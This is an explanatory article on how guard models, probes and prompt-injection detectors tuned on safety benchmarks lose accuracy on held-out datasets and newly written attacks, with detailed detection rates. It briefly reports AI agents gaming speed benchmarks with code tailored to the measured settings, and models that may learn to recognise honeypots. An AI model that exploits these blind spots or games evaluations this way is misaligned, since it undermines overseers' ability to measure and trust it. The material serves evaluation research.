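# How safety tools and evaluations tuned on one benchmark perform on newer kinds of task

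## What tuning on a benchmark means, and how held-out performance is measured

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. AI developers use benchmarks to measure how often a language model does something harmful, or how well an added tool catches or blocks the harm. A task can be a single prompt, such as a request for help with a burglary, or a simulated environment in which an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) has to pay a bill or sort a mailbox while an attacker interferes. Because the tasks stay the same for months or years, results remain comparable across systems, but developers also come to know the tasks well. A tool can then end up fitting the benchmark better than it fits the situations it was built for. Researchers measure this gap by testing the tool on tasks that developers did not use to build it.

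### Task families, and what developers tune

A task family is a group of benchmark tasks that share a setting, a format or a type of harm, such as all tasks set in a banking app. A benchmark usually has far fewer families than tasks. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, contains 155 attack cases, but these derive from 47 original tasks and fall into six risk domains. Whether it should count as a test with 155 parts or with six depends on what one wants to conclude from it. A safety claim depends on coverage, the share of relevant situations that an evaluation gives evidence about, and the number of cases is a poor guide to coverage. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour, reports that counts of covered risks overstate how thoroughly benchmarks test those risks, and that the choice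 of benchmark can reverse a ranking.

Developers tune several kinds of safety tools and evaluations on benchmarks. Guard models are separate models that label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Probes are small classifiers that do a similar job by reading a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. Some lie detectors are probes. Defences against prompt injection protect agents from instructions that are hidden in web pages, emails or other material they read and are meant to divert them from the user's task. Evaluators also rely on judges, which are models that score another model's outputs, and a badly tuned judge makes every result that depends on it unreliable.

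Models can also be tuned on a benchmark. A developer may train a model on honeypot scenarios, staged situations that offer it a chance to misbehave, until it stops misbehaving in them. It is then unclear whether the model has learned to behave well or only to recognize honeypots.

### Tuning by training and tuning by selection

Tuning a tool on a benchmark means training it on the benchmark's tasks or close imitations of them, or choosing and adjusting it based on its scores there. The use of scores is easier to overlook because people tend to think of tuning as training.

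The crudest way to tune on a benchmark is to train on its test questions. For *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers trained versions of T5, a small and old language model, on the public test items of HELM Lite, a collection of standard language tasks. One version then scored 93.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, compared with 80.9% for the best model on the official leaderboard. Nobody would deploy that model, but test questions can also leak into training by accident, when they appear in web pages that a developer collects. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports such contamination for 13.8% of 513 sampled MMLU questions, and estimates that it adds three to five points of accuracy, depending on the subject.

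Training on close imitations of test items is a less obvious problem, because no test item leaks. *ATBench* (2026) presents a benchmark of recorded agent runs that a safety evaluator has to label. It used the program that generated the benchmark to make 2,000 more runs, trained a small model on them, and tested the model on the benchmark. The new runs had their own scenarios and tools but followed the same taxonomy of risks. A high score after such training shows how well the model does on data similar to its training data, so the paper also reports a second test outside ATBench.

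In tuning by selection, a developer uses benchmark scores to choose between versions of a tool, without training on the benchmark. For example, a developer might run ten versions of a guard model on the benchmark and keep the best. Suppose all ten would be right 80% of the time in the long run, and the benchmark has 200 tasks. Chance alone would give each score a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and the highest of ten independent scores would on average be about 84%. The developer would then report a score about four points too high. In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because versions of one tool tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so their scores differ less.

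Selection of this kind happens at large scale. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous replies. The study identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4, under a policy that let some companies publish only their best result. It also gives an example of the training route. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a similar test set, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

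Safety research also has less obvious cases of tuning on a benchmark. *SafeBranch* (2026), a study of household robots in a simulator, split 110 tasks with safety risks into 78 for training and 32 for evaluation. It used the same 32 tasks both to pick the best checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) and to report the result. The paper discloses this and treats every method alike, which keeps the comparison between methods fair. But the absolute scores may be inflated, because picking the best checkpoint favors lucky results, and a single lucky success among 32 tasks adds about three percentage points.

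### Four strengths of holding out

A held-out set consists of tasks that the developers did not use to train, choose or adjust the tool or evaluation being tested. How informative a result on it is depends on what they held out. Four arrangements are common.

The weakest kind of held-out test sets aside a random selection of tasks from one benchmark. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, held out 72 tasks at random in each run. It also scored each model with a different judge from the one behind its training data, so that a model could not gain from having learned one judge's preferences. A random split can detect memorisation of particular tasks, but not dependence on features that all the tasks share, because the held-out tasks come from the same authors, settings and templates as the rest. It can also miss memorisation when some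 tasks are variants of one another. A random split of SkillSafetyBench's 155 cases, for instance, would put variants of the same original task on both sides.

Holding out a whole dataset is a stricter test. ATBench did this by testing its evaluator, which was trained on synthetic runs, on R-Judge, a dataset built from real records of agent interactions. Work on detectors of malicious prompts does it in rotation, training on all datasets but one and testing on the one left out. A tool that relied on one dataset's phrasing, length or formatting will score lower on this test. A different dataset may not contain a new kind of task, though, since two teams can independently collect the same well-known attacks. Scores can also drop because the second team draws the line between safe and unsafe in a different place, which lowers the score of even a perfectly consistent classifier.

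Sometimes developers hold out a whole family of tasks, for example by tuning an agent defence on email and calendar tasks and testing it on banking. The result then measures transfer from one kind of task to another, and it can differ by kind. *SafeCoEvo* (2026), which presents a defence that adapts while the agent runs, kept whole scenarios out of both the tuning data and the validation set. It found strong transfer to unseen security scenarios (those with an attacker) but limited gains on unseen safety scenarios. The weakness of this method is that the developers knew the held-out family existed, and this may have influenced their design even if they never tuned on its data. The family also belongs to the same benchmark, and its boundaries reflect what seemed natural to whoever grouped the tasks.

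Only task families written after development ended rule out the possibility that developers tuned for them, even unconsciously, so these families come nearest to what a deployed tool meets. *BELLS* (2024), an early framework for testing safeguards, reserved separate categories for established failures, emerging failures and next-generation system designs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that evaluators report the gap between attack success on known and novel attack families alongside the usual score. People who write new tasks often know where existing tools are weak and aim there, so the measured drop may be larger than an average new family would cause. A new family also loses its value as a held-out test after it becomes public, because the next round of developers will tune on it.

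None of the four arrangements deals with evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Even a new scenario can look like a test, and a model that recognises it as one may behave differently.

### The scores, and what each one leaves out

When a detector outputs a number, as probes and most guard models do, researchers often report its AUROC (or AUC), the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A lie detector with an AUROC of 0.9 scores the lie higher in nine of ten random pairs of a lie and an honest answer. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

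A deployed detector must either flag an input or not, so someone has to choose a score threshold. Developers usually fix the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged, and measure what share of attacks the detector catches at that rate. For example, if a guard model's threshold is set so that it flags 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts, and it then flags 700 of 1,000 attacks, it catches 70% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. On new data, the AUROC can stay the same while the false positive rate at the old threshold changes. Suppose every prompt from a new source, harmless or not, scores higher by the same modest amount. The order of the prompts within that source doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC, but the old threshold now flags far more than 1% of the harmless prompts.

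Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. If 30 of 200 injected emails get the agent to send money, the rate is 15%. It should be reported alongside utility, the share of legitimate user tasks that the agent completes, because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robotic manipulation, reports a similar problem with measuring only the share of safe runs, since control programs that never act are often counted as safe.

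A test set's mix of safe and unsafe cases limits which of these scores can be computed. *RePolicy* (2026), a study of safeguards for agents, tabulates six agent-safety benchmarks. One of them, AgentHazard, has 2,653 unsafe cases and no safe ones, so it cannot yield a false positive rate or an AUROC. In another, HINTBench, 583 of 709 cases are unsafe, so a classifier that always answers "unsafe" would be right 82% of the time.

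The held-out gap is the score on the tuned benchmark minus the score on held-out tasks, in percentage points. Lower is better for attack success rate, so worse performance on held-out tasks gives a negative gap, which is clearer to describe as a rise in attack success rate.

### Splitting a gap into three parts

A held-out gap has more than one possible cause, and a formula from image recognition separates them. It comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, who wrote it for error rates; it holds just as well for scores. Let S be the score on the benchmark, D the score one would expect on fresh tasks of the same kind, D′ the score one would expect on the new kind of task, and S′ the score actually measured on a sample of the new kind. Then

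S − S′ = (S − D) + (D − D′) + (D′ − S′).

D and D′ cancel, so this is true by algebra alone, but each bracket measures a different effect. The first is the effect of test-set reuse, which Recht and colleagues call the adaptivity gap. It is the amount by which the benchmark score overstates performance on equivalent tasks because developers tuned on that test set. The second is the effect of the change of task. Researchers call the change itself a distribution shift, meaning a systematic difference between the tasks used in development and those met later. The third is sampling error, the chance variation that comes from which new tasks were included in the test.

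In an invented example, a guard model scores S = 96% on its benchmark. Its developers write a great many fresh prompts of exactly the same kind, and it scores D = 93% on those. On 100 prompts of a new kind, it scores S′ = 60%. Of the 36-point gap between S and S′, 3 points (96 − 93) come from reuse of the benchmark, and the best estimate for the effect of the change of task is the other 33 (93 − 60). The standard error of a 60% score on 100 prompts is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 points. A 95% interval extends roughly twice that far, about 10 points either way, so the change of task lowers the score by somewhere between 23 and 43 points. With 1,000 new prompts, the margin would shrink to about 3 points.

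That margin covers only new prompts of this one new kind. A margin for the next kind would depend on the number of families tested rather than the number of prompts.

D is the easiest measurement for studies to skip. Someone who reports only 96% and 60% cannot say whether the developers overfitted their test set or the new tasks are different, and a fresh copy of the old benchmark would fix only the first problem. Even a clean estimate of D − D′ does not show whether the new tasks are unfamiliar to the tool or harder for everyone. Telling these apart requires results on both sets from a baseline that nobody tuned on the old tasks, such as human answers or an untuned model.

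### What rebuilt test sets found

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had compared image classifiers for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it, using new pictures from the same photo site and a similar period, and giving paid annotators nearly the same instructions. The new set had 10,000 images, enough to keep sampling error to about one percentage point. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, with 2,000 images. Classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

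The researchers concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder. If reuse of the old test set had caused the drop, the newest models, which had come out of the longest tuning, should have lost the most, but they did not. The models' ranking barely changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one (1.7 for CIFAR-10). The researchers could also move average accuracy by 14 points just by changing how strictly they chose among correctly labelled images. They conceded that their argument does not rule out a constant penalty from reuse, equal for all models.

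Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the replication matched new images to old ones. After correction, about 3.6 of the 11.7 percentage points remained unexplained. It took two teams and two papers to work out what made up the gap between nearly identical test sets, which is a reason for caution in inferring the cause of a single gap between very different ones.

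*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) cleanly separates the effect of reusing a benchmark from the effect of changing the task. The study ran more than 100 models submitted to SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, on four new test sets. The models scored about as before on fresh Wikipedia passages, so years of reuse had barely inflated their scores. On test sets built the same way from other texts, average F1 (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) fell by 3.8 points for newspaper articles, 14.0 for Reddit posts and 17.4 for Amazon reviews. Human scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0, so most of the loss on Reddit and Amazon was specific to the models.

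GSM1k is the best-known replication for modern language models. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k, a public set of grade-school maths problems, and kept the new ones private. They checked the match in several ways. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, where chance is 20%, and people working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old.

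Some models still scored up to 8% lower on the new set. Since the new problems were no harder, this drop belongs mostly in the first bracket. Contamination is the likely source, because models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k items tended to have larger gaps. The Phi and Mistral families lost points at almost every size, while the leading models of the day lost little or nothing. Such uneven drops can reorder models whose old scores were close together, which makes this result less tidy than the ImageNet one. Even the most overfitted models could solve many of the new problems.

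A preserved ranking helps someone choose between two guard models, but it is less useful for estimating how many attacks will get through, because that depends on the models' absolute performance, which changed.

### Test-set reuse in the language-model era

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that ordinary reuse of a benchmark does modest damage, and has begun to identify the conditions under which it does more.

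Some results are reassuring. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and text classifiers and, in each run, chose the best of 30 settings once by the test set and once by a separate validation set. Choosing on the test set inflated scores. On CIFAR-10, however, it gave no advantage in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same settings, and the inflation was generally smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings hardly changed. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared the order of 47 public models on original and paraphrased test items and found a rank correlation of 0.997; against newly written items it was 0.972. The models are from the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, so the result may not hold for current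 ones. The method was able to detect contamination, since a model deliberately included after heavy training on GSM8k test items fell 17 places when the items were reworded.

One explanation for why reuse does so little harm is that developers react only to clear improvements on the best score so far, and so extract little information from the test set. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports many criteria. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test set must grow with the square root of k in the worst case. For 10,000 submissions, ignoring constants, the natural logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100.

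Allouah and Duchi also attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks, submitting thousands of random rules for routing each prompt to one of two models and then combining the rules by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the attacker's final entry came first on the reused test set but not on held-out data in 49% of trials, on average. When it showed the task-by-task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, the figure was 95%. These were deliberate attacks, and they leave open how often the problem arises in normal development. Safety benchmarks nonetheless report many numbers at once, such as attack success, utility and false positives, often separately for each family.

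The other new condition is automated development. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI agents do machine-learning research on eight datasets. The agents did as well when their only feedback was whether each attempt beat the previous best. Fresh agents could largely reproduce the results from a 32-token description of the strategy, which is too short to contain much information about particular test items. The agents did overfit when they were given the validation data itself and told to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out one.

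It can happen without such an instruction. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) had three leading language models write fast programs for graphics chips, in a loop that kept a new version whenever its measured speed improved. Of 53 programs that beat the starting version on the measured settings, 16 failed to carry the gain over to a setting held out until the end. Two of the 16 had hit the limits of the hardware, but most contained code tailored to the measured settings. One ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting version on the measured settings but only 0.90 times as fast on the held-out setting.

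Three task descriptions accidentally named the held-out setting, and some of the models wrote a special branch for it and passed. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the runs, those branches disappeared. The overall pass rate stayed the same, but one program's speed on the held-out setting fell from 2.31 times that of the original program to 0.68 times.

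## Detectors of malicious prompts tested on datasets they never saw

Companies that run AI agents often place a detector in front of the model to catch malicious prompts. Some of these prompts openly ask for something harmful, while others are prompt injections or jailbreaks, worded to bypass a model's restrictions. Published detectors often reach an AUC above 0.99, but usually on test prompts from the same datasets as their training prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much of that performance remains when a detector is tested on a dataset not used in its training.

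### Eighteen datasets and a simple probe

Fomin combined 18 public datasets into a collection of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The table lists the datasets by kind and gives his main detector's accuracy on each one when trained only on the others.

| Kind of prompt | Datasets (number of prompts) | Share malicious | Accuracy as the unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | AdvBench (520), HarmBench (400) | 100%, 100% | 90.8%, 42.8% |
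| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak (2,210), Yanismiraoui (1,034) | 91%, 100% | 78.6%, 55.8% |
| Injections hidden in other material | BIPIA (15,000), InjecAgent (1,054), LLMail (9,998) | 95%, 100%, 100% | 63.1%, 98.9%, 71.4% |
| Attempts to extract a password | Mosscap and Gandalf (10,114 together) | 100% | 79.4% |
| Mixed collections | Jayavibhav (10,000), Qualifire (5,000), SafeGuard (8,236), Deepset (546) | 50%, 40%, 30%, 37% | 69.1%, 77.8%, 96.7%, 77.7% |
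| Harmless text | Enron (10,000), OpenOrca (9,997), Dolly (10,000), 10k Prompts (9,924), SoftAge (1,001) | 0% | 82.6%, 98.0%, 99.6%, 92.4%, 95.1% |

The detectors were linear probes on four language models. The most detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. For each prompt, the probe takes the 4,096 activations in the model's last layer at the point where the user's message ends. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

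P(malicious) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as malicious. Fomin kept the probe simple so that the results would reflect the testing method rather than the probe's design.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation has four steps:

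1. Set one dataset aside, for example Enron, a collection of company emails.
2. Train a probe on all the other datasets.
3. Use that probe to score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat with the next dataset until each has had its turn.

Each prompt then has one score, from a probe trained without any data from that prompt's dataset. Gandalf and Mosscap use the same instruction to guard the same password, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 rounds.

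He compared this with the usual method, five-fold cross-validation, which splits the combined prompts at random into five parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four. The AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test splits that six of the datasets provide. It fell to 0.912 when he left out whole datasets, which means the probe ordered about 88 pairs in every 1,000 wrongly instead of 4. Across the four models, the gap between the two methods ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

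The probe did as well on the official test splits as in cross-validation, which suggests it hadn't simply memorised individual prompts. Its performance dropped on datasets it hadn't seen.

The drop in accuracy also varied widely between datasets. Accuracy on Jayavibhav was 69.1% when the dataset was unseen, 25.4 points lower than the 94.5% on its official test split. The gap was 20.1 points for Mosscap, 18.0 for Qualifire, 16.6 for Enron, 2.5 for Deepset and 1.2 for SafeGuard. Deepset's test split contains only 116 prompts, so its true gap could be zero or as much as 10 points.

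The AUC of 0.912 has a narrow 95% confidence interval (0.911 to 0.915), but that interval accounts for variation among prompts, not among datasets. Accuracy ranged from 42.8% to 99.6% across the 17 datasets.

### Whether pooling the scores inflates the gap

The figure of 0.912 may be flawed because Fomin pooled the scores of all 17 probes before computing the AUC. Many of its comparisons are therefore between a malicious prompt scored by one probe and a harmless prompt scored by another. If the probes give scores in different ranges, the pooled AUC can be low even when each probe ranks every malicious prompt in its own dataset above every harmless one.

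Suppose one probe scores a harmless prompt 0.1 and a malicious one 0.4, while a second probe scores its harmless prompt 0.6 and its malicious one 0.9. Each probe has an AUC of 1 on its own dataset. Pooling the scores lowers the AUC to 0.75, because in one of the four pairs of harmless and malicious prompts, the malicious prompt (0.4) scores below the harmless one (0.6). The scales did differ in the experiment, where the best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 for Jayavibhav.

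Pooling datasets can also inflate the probes' scores, because it adds easy comparisons, such as ranking an attack hidden in a tool's output above a trivia question from another dataset.

Six of the datasets contain both malicious and harmless prompts, and a single probe scores each one, so an AUC can be computed within each dataset without pooling. These AUCs ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA to 0.994 for SafeGuard. Fomin also built a second version of the probe on a different representation of the activations. Its average AUC over the six datasets was 0.867, compared with a pooled AUC of 0.838. The comparison is rough because the pooled figure covers all 17 datasets. But the average within datasets was not close to 1, which suggests that pooling did not cause most of the loss.

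A badly placed threshold doesn't explain the largest accuracy gap either. On Jayavibhav, moving from 0.5 to the best threshold would have raised F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, by less than one point. On BIPIA it would have raised F1 by 17 points, so the threshold was a large part of the problem there. The gap of 8.4 points is therefore real, although its exact size depends on how one combines the datasets.

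### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

Fomin attributes the gap to "dataset shortcuts". Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a probe can classify their prompts correctly by detecting which dataset they came from, even if it can't detect an attack.

A classifier trained to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time in cross-validation, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Based on the dataset sizes in the table, a detector would be right about 90% of the time if it only identified each prompt's dataset perfectly and always gave that dataset's more common label. The actual probe averaged 81.8% on datasets it had not seen.

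The probe may have partly learned to judge emails by their source, which would explain its errors on Enron and LLMail. When Enron is left out of training, most of the remaining training emails come from LLMail and BIPIA, and nearly all of those contain attacks. The probe then flags 17% of Enron's ordinary office emails. When LLMail is left out instead, the training emails include 10,000 harmless ones from Enron, and the probe misses 29% of LLMail's attacks.

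Datasets with only one label can't fully explain the gaps, because Jayavibhav is half malicious and half harmless and had the largest gap of the six. Part of that gap may simply be because Jayavibhav was labeled using a different definition of "unsafe" from the other datasets.

### The retention score, with an example

To find out which parts of a probe depend on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. He trained a probe on these features, so that each had its own weight, and then checked how much of the weight survived when he removed a dataset from training:

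r_j = min over i of ( w_j without dataset i / w_j )

In this formula, w_j is the weight of feature j in the probe trained on all the datasets. The retention r_j is the smallest fraction of that weight that remains after removing any one dataset.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a feature has a weight of 2.00. Its weight is 1.90 after retraining without Enron, 1.50 without Mosscap and 0.06 without Jayavibhav, which are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.03 of the original. If no other dataset gives a smaller fraction, the retention is 0.03. Nearly all of the feature's apparent value as a sign of attack came from Jayavibhav. Fomin found a real feature whose retention was 3% for the same reason. A negative retention would mean that the feature counts as a sign of harmlessness once the dataset is removed.

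Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 50%. Of the 50 features with the most weight, 14 (28%) were shortcuts, and elsewhere in the paper the share reaches 44%. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and for the same 50 features it would be 14% with a cut-off of 30% and 56% with a cut-off of 70%.

Eight of the 14 shortcuts were about as common in harmless prompts as in malicious ones, and mostly reflected a dataset's format, such as the signatures in Enron's emails. The other six were clearly more common in malicious prompts and looked like real signs of an attack. Only retraining without certain datasets showed that they were unreliable.

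The retention score helps explain individual decisions. If the invented feature has an activation of 0.5 on a prompt, it adds 0.5 × 2.00 = 1.00 to the sum behind the detector's score, and an ordinary explanation would list it near the top. Multiplying by the retention score reduces its importance to 0.03, so more dependable features move up the list.

The score is much weaker as an explanation of the gap. When Fomin switched off all the shortcut features, the average AUC within the six mixed datasets only went from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features carried the same information. He concludes that the score is a diagnostic tool and that the gap comes from broader differences between the datasets. The feature analysis also covers only the second version of the probe, while the headline figure of 0.912 comes from the version that reads the activations directly.

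### Remedies that did not close the gap

Group DRO and DANN are standard methods for training on data from several sources. Group DRO adjusts training to improve results on whichever group is currently doing worst, and DANN penalises a model for using features that reveal where an example came from. In Fomin's preliminary experiments, these methods reduced errors on one dataset but increased them on another. In one case, accuracy rose by 13 points on BIPIA and fell by 9 on Mosscap. The results also changed with the random starting point.

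Changing the probe didn't solve the problem either. A small neural network reached a pooled AUC of 0.841 on unseen datasets, lower than the simple probe's 0.912. Labeling each prompt by whether its activations were closer to the average for malicious prompts or the average for harmless ones gave 76.0% accuracy, against the probe's 81.8%. Reading activations from another layer or position helped on some datasets and hurt on others. On LLMail, for example, reading them a few tokens later cut the detection rate from 71% to 29%.

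Using a larger model made little difference to the average, but results on individual datasets changed a great deal. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct averaged 82.5% to 83.0%. The last-layer probe detected 94.6% of the attacks in Mosscap, up from 79.4% with the smaller model, but only 64.8% of those in InjecAgent, down from 98.9%.

### Leaving out a whole kind of attack

The available results don't show that detectors do worse when their training data lacks a whole kind of attack than when it lacks one dataset, even though the remaining datasets can contain the same kind of attack as the missing one. The main reason is how these tests treat harmless prompts.

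AdvGuard detects attempts to make an AI assistant reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) left each of four families of attack out of training in turn and tested AdvGuard on the missing family. It caught 99.98% of the attacks on average and raised no false alarms. But the harmless prompts in training and testing came from a single pool, so a detector can pass the test by learning to recognize that pool and flagging everything else. Fomin raises this objection to TaskTracker, an earlier probe for prompt injections that achieved an AUC above 0.99 on new types of attack mixed with harmless text from familiar sources.

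In two of his own tests, leaving out a dataset removes a whole kind of attack from the training data. InjecAgent is the only dataset that hides its attacks in the replies of software tools, and Mosscap, with Gandalf merged into it, is the only one made up of attempts to extract a password. The probe caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks and 79.4% of the Mosscap attacks without having trained on either kind. It caught only 42.8% of the HarmBench attacks, even though its training data included AdvBench, another set of direct harmful requests. The names of attack categories are evidently a poor guide to how well a probe trained on some datasets will work on another.

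The InjecAgent figure is somewhat suspect because every prompt in that dataset is malicious. A probe that flagged all tool replies, including harmless ones, would score 100%.

### Evidence from other teams

Fomin, the only author of *When Benchmarks Lie*, works at Zenity, a security company with a commercial interest in showing that existing detectors miss attacks on agents. He presented the paper at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and workshop papers usually get a less strict review than those in the main programme. He has released his code, but no one appears to have independently rerun the experiment.

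In a similar study that preceded Fomin's, *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each time with one harmless and one malicious dataset. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on further prompts from the same two datasets, but ranged from 0% to 43% on malicious prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which the probes had not seen. Accuracy fell much more than in Fomin's study, probably because each label came from a single dataset, so a probe only needed to learn to tell the two datasets apart.

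Wang and colleagues also tested more directly what the probes had learned. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt and keep the rest, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly accepted only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts. After GPT-4o reworded a selection of them without changing the meaning, the probes accepted 83% to 100%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of the malicious datasets. They also reacted to single words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a program).

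Other developers have begun to use similar tests. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested their own company's detector on each of 16 public datasets in turn, after training it on the others. Its F1 was about 98.6% in ordinary cross-validation, but on one unseen dataset, made up of unusual role-playing prompts, it scored far below its average on the rest. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which some datasets are never used to design features, train or choose a model, or set the threshold. Leaving out each dataset in turn can't offer that protection, because every dataset is used for training in most rounds and the developer sees the results on all of them.

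### Off-the-shelf detectors on the same prompts

Fomin ran three ready-made alternatives to the probe on his collection: Meta's guard models PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard 3, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself, which he asked whether a prompt was safe. At its default threshold, the probe caught more indirect injections than any of them, but it also flagged 6.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% to 4.4% for the others. For a fairer comparison, the table shows results with the probe's threshold adjusted to match each alternative's false positive rate.

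| Detector | False positives | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Attacks in tool replies | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | cannot process | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 24.3% | 11.5% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | cannot process | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 87.9% | 54.1% |
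| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 21.5% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 94.5% | 63.4% |

If an operator can tolerate false alarms on 3% or 4% of harmless prompts, the probe is much better at catching injections. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, PromptGuard 2 catches more jailbreaks, indirect injections and password extractions than the probe, but fewer harmful requests, and it cannot process attacks in tool replies. The probe has a small advantage in this table because Fomin set its thresholds on harmless prompts from the unseen datasets, which a real operator wouldn't have. He also tried only one wording of the question to Llama, and a better one might narrow the difference.

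An operator normally has to set a detector's threshold on familiar data and keep it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested this practice on two sizes of PromptGuard 2 and a detector from another company, ProtectAI. He set each threshold to allow 1% false positives on Deepset's harmless prompts, then kept it fixed. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack.

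Some of BIPIA's attacks are instructions, hidden in emails and tables, to do something harmless but unwanted, such as answering in code or in another language. All three detectors let through attacks of this kind, though the test included only 150 of them. Across all kinds of attack, the detectors gave the ones they missed an average probability of at most 1% of being attacks, so slightly lowering the threshold would have caught few of them.

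## Guard models facing newly written prompts and new threats

Developers can't train a guard model on attacks that nobody has written yet, so much of its value depends on how it handles prompts it wasn't trained on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study.

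Most of the new prompts avoid openly harmful wording and present the request as, for example, corporate security work or academic research. All nine guards in the comparison were less accurate on the new prompts.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Gap (points) | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |
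| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 83–84% | 37–45% |
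| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |

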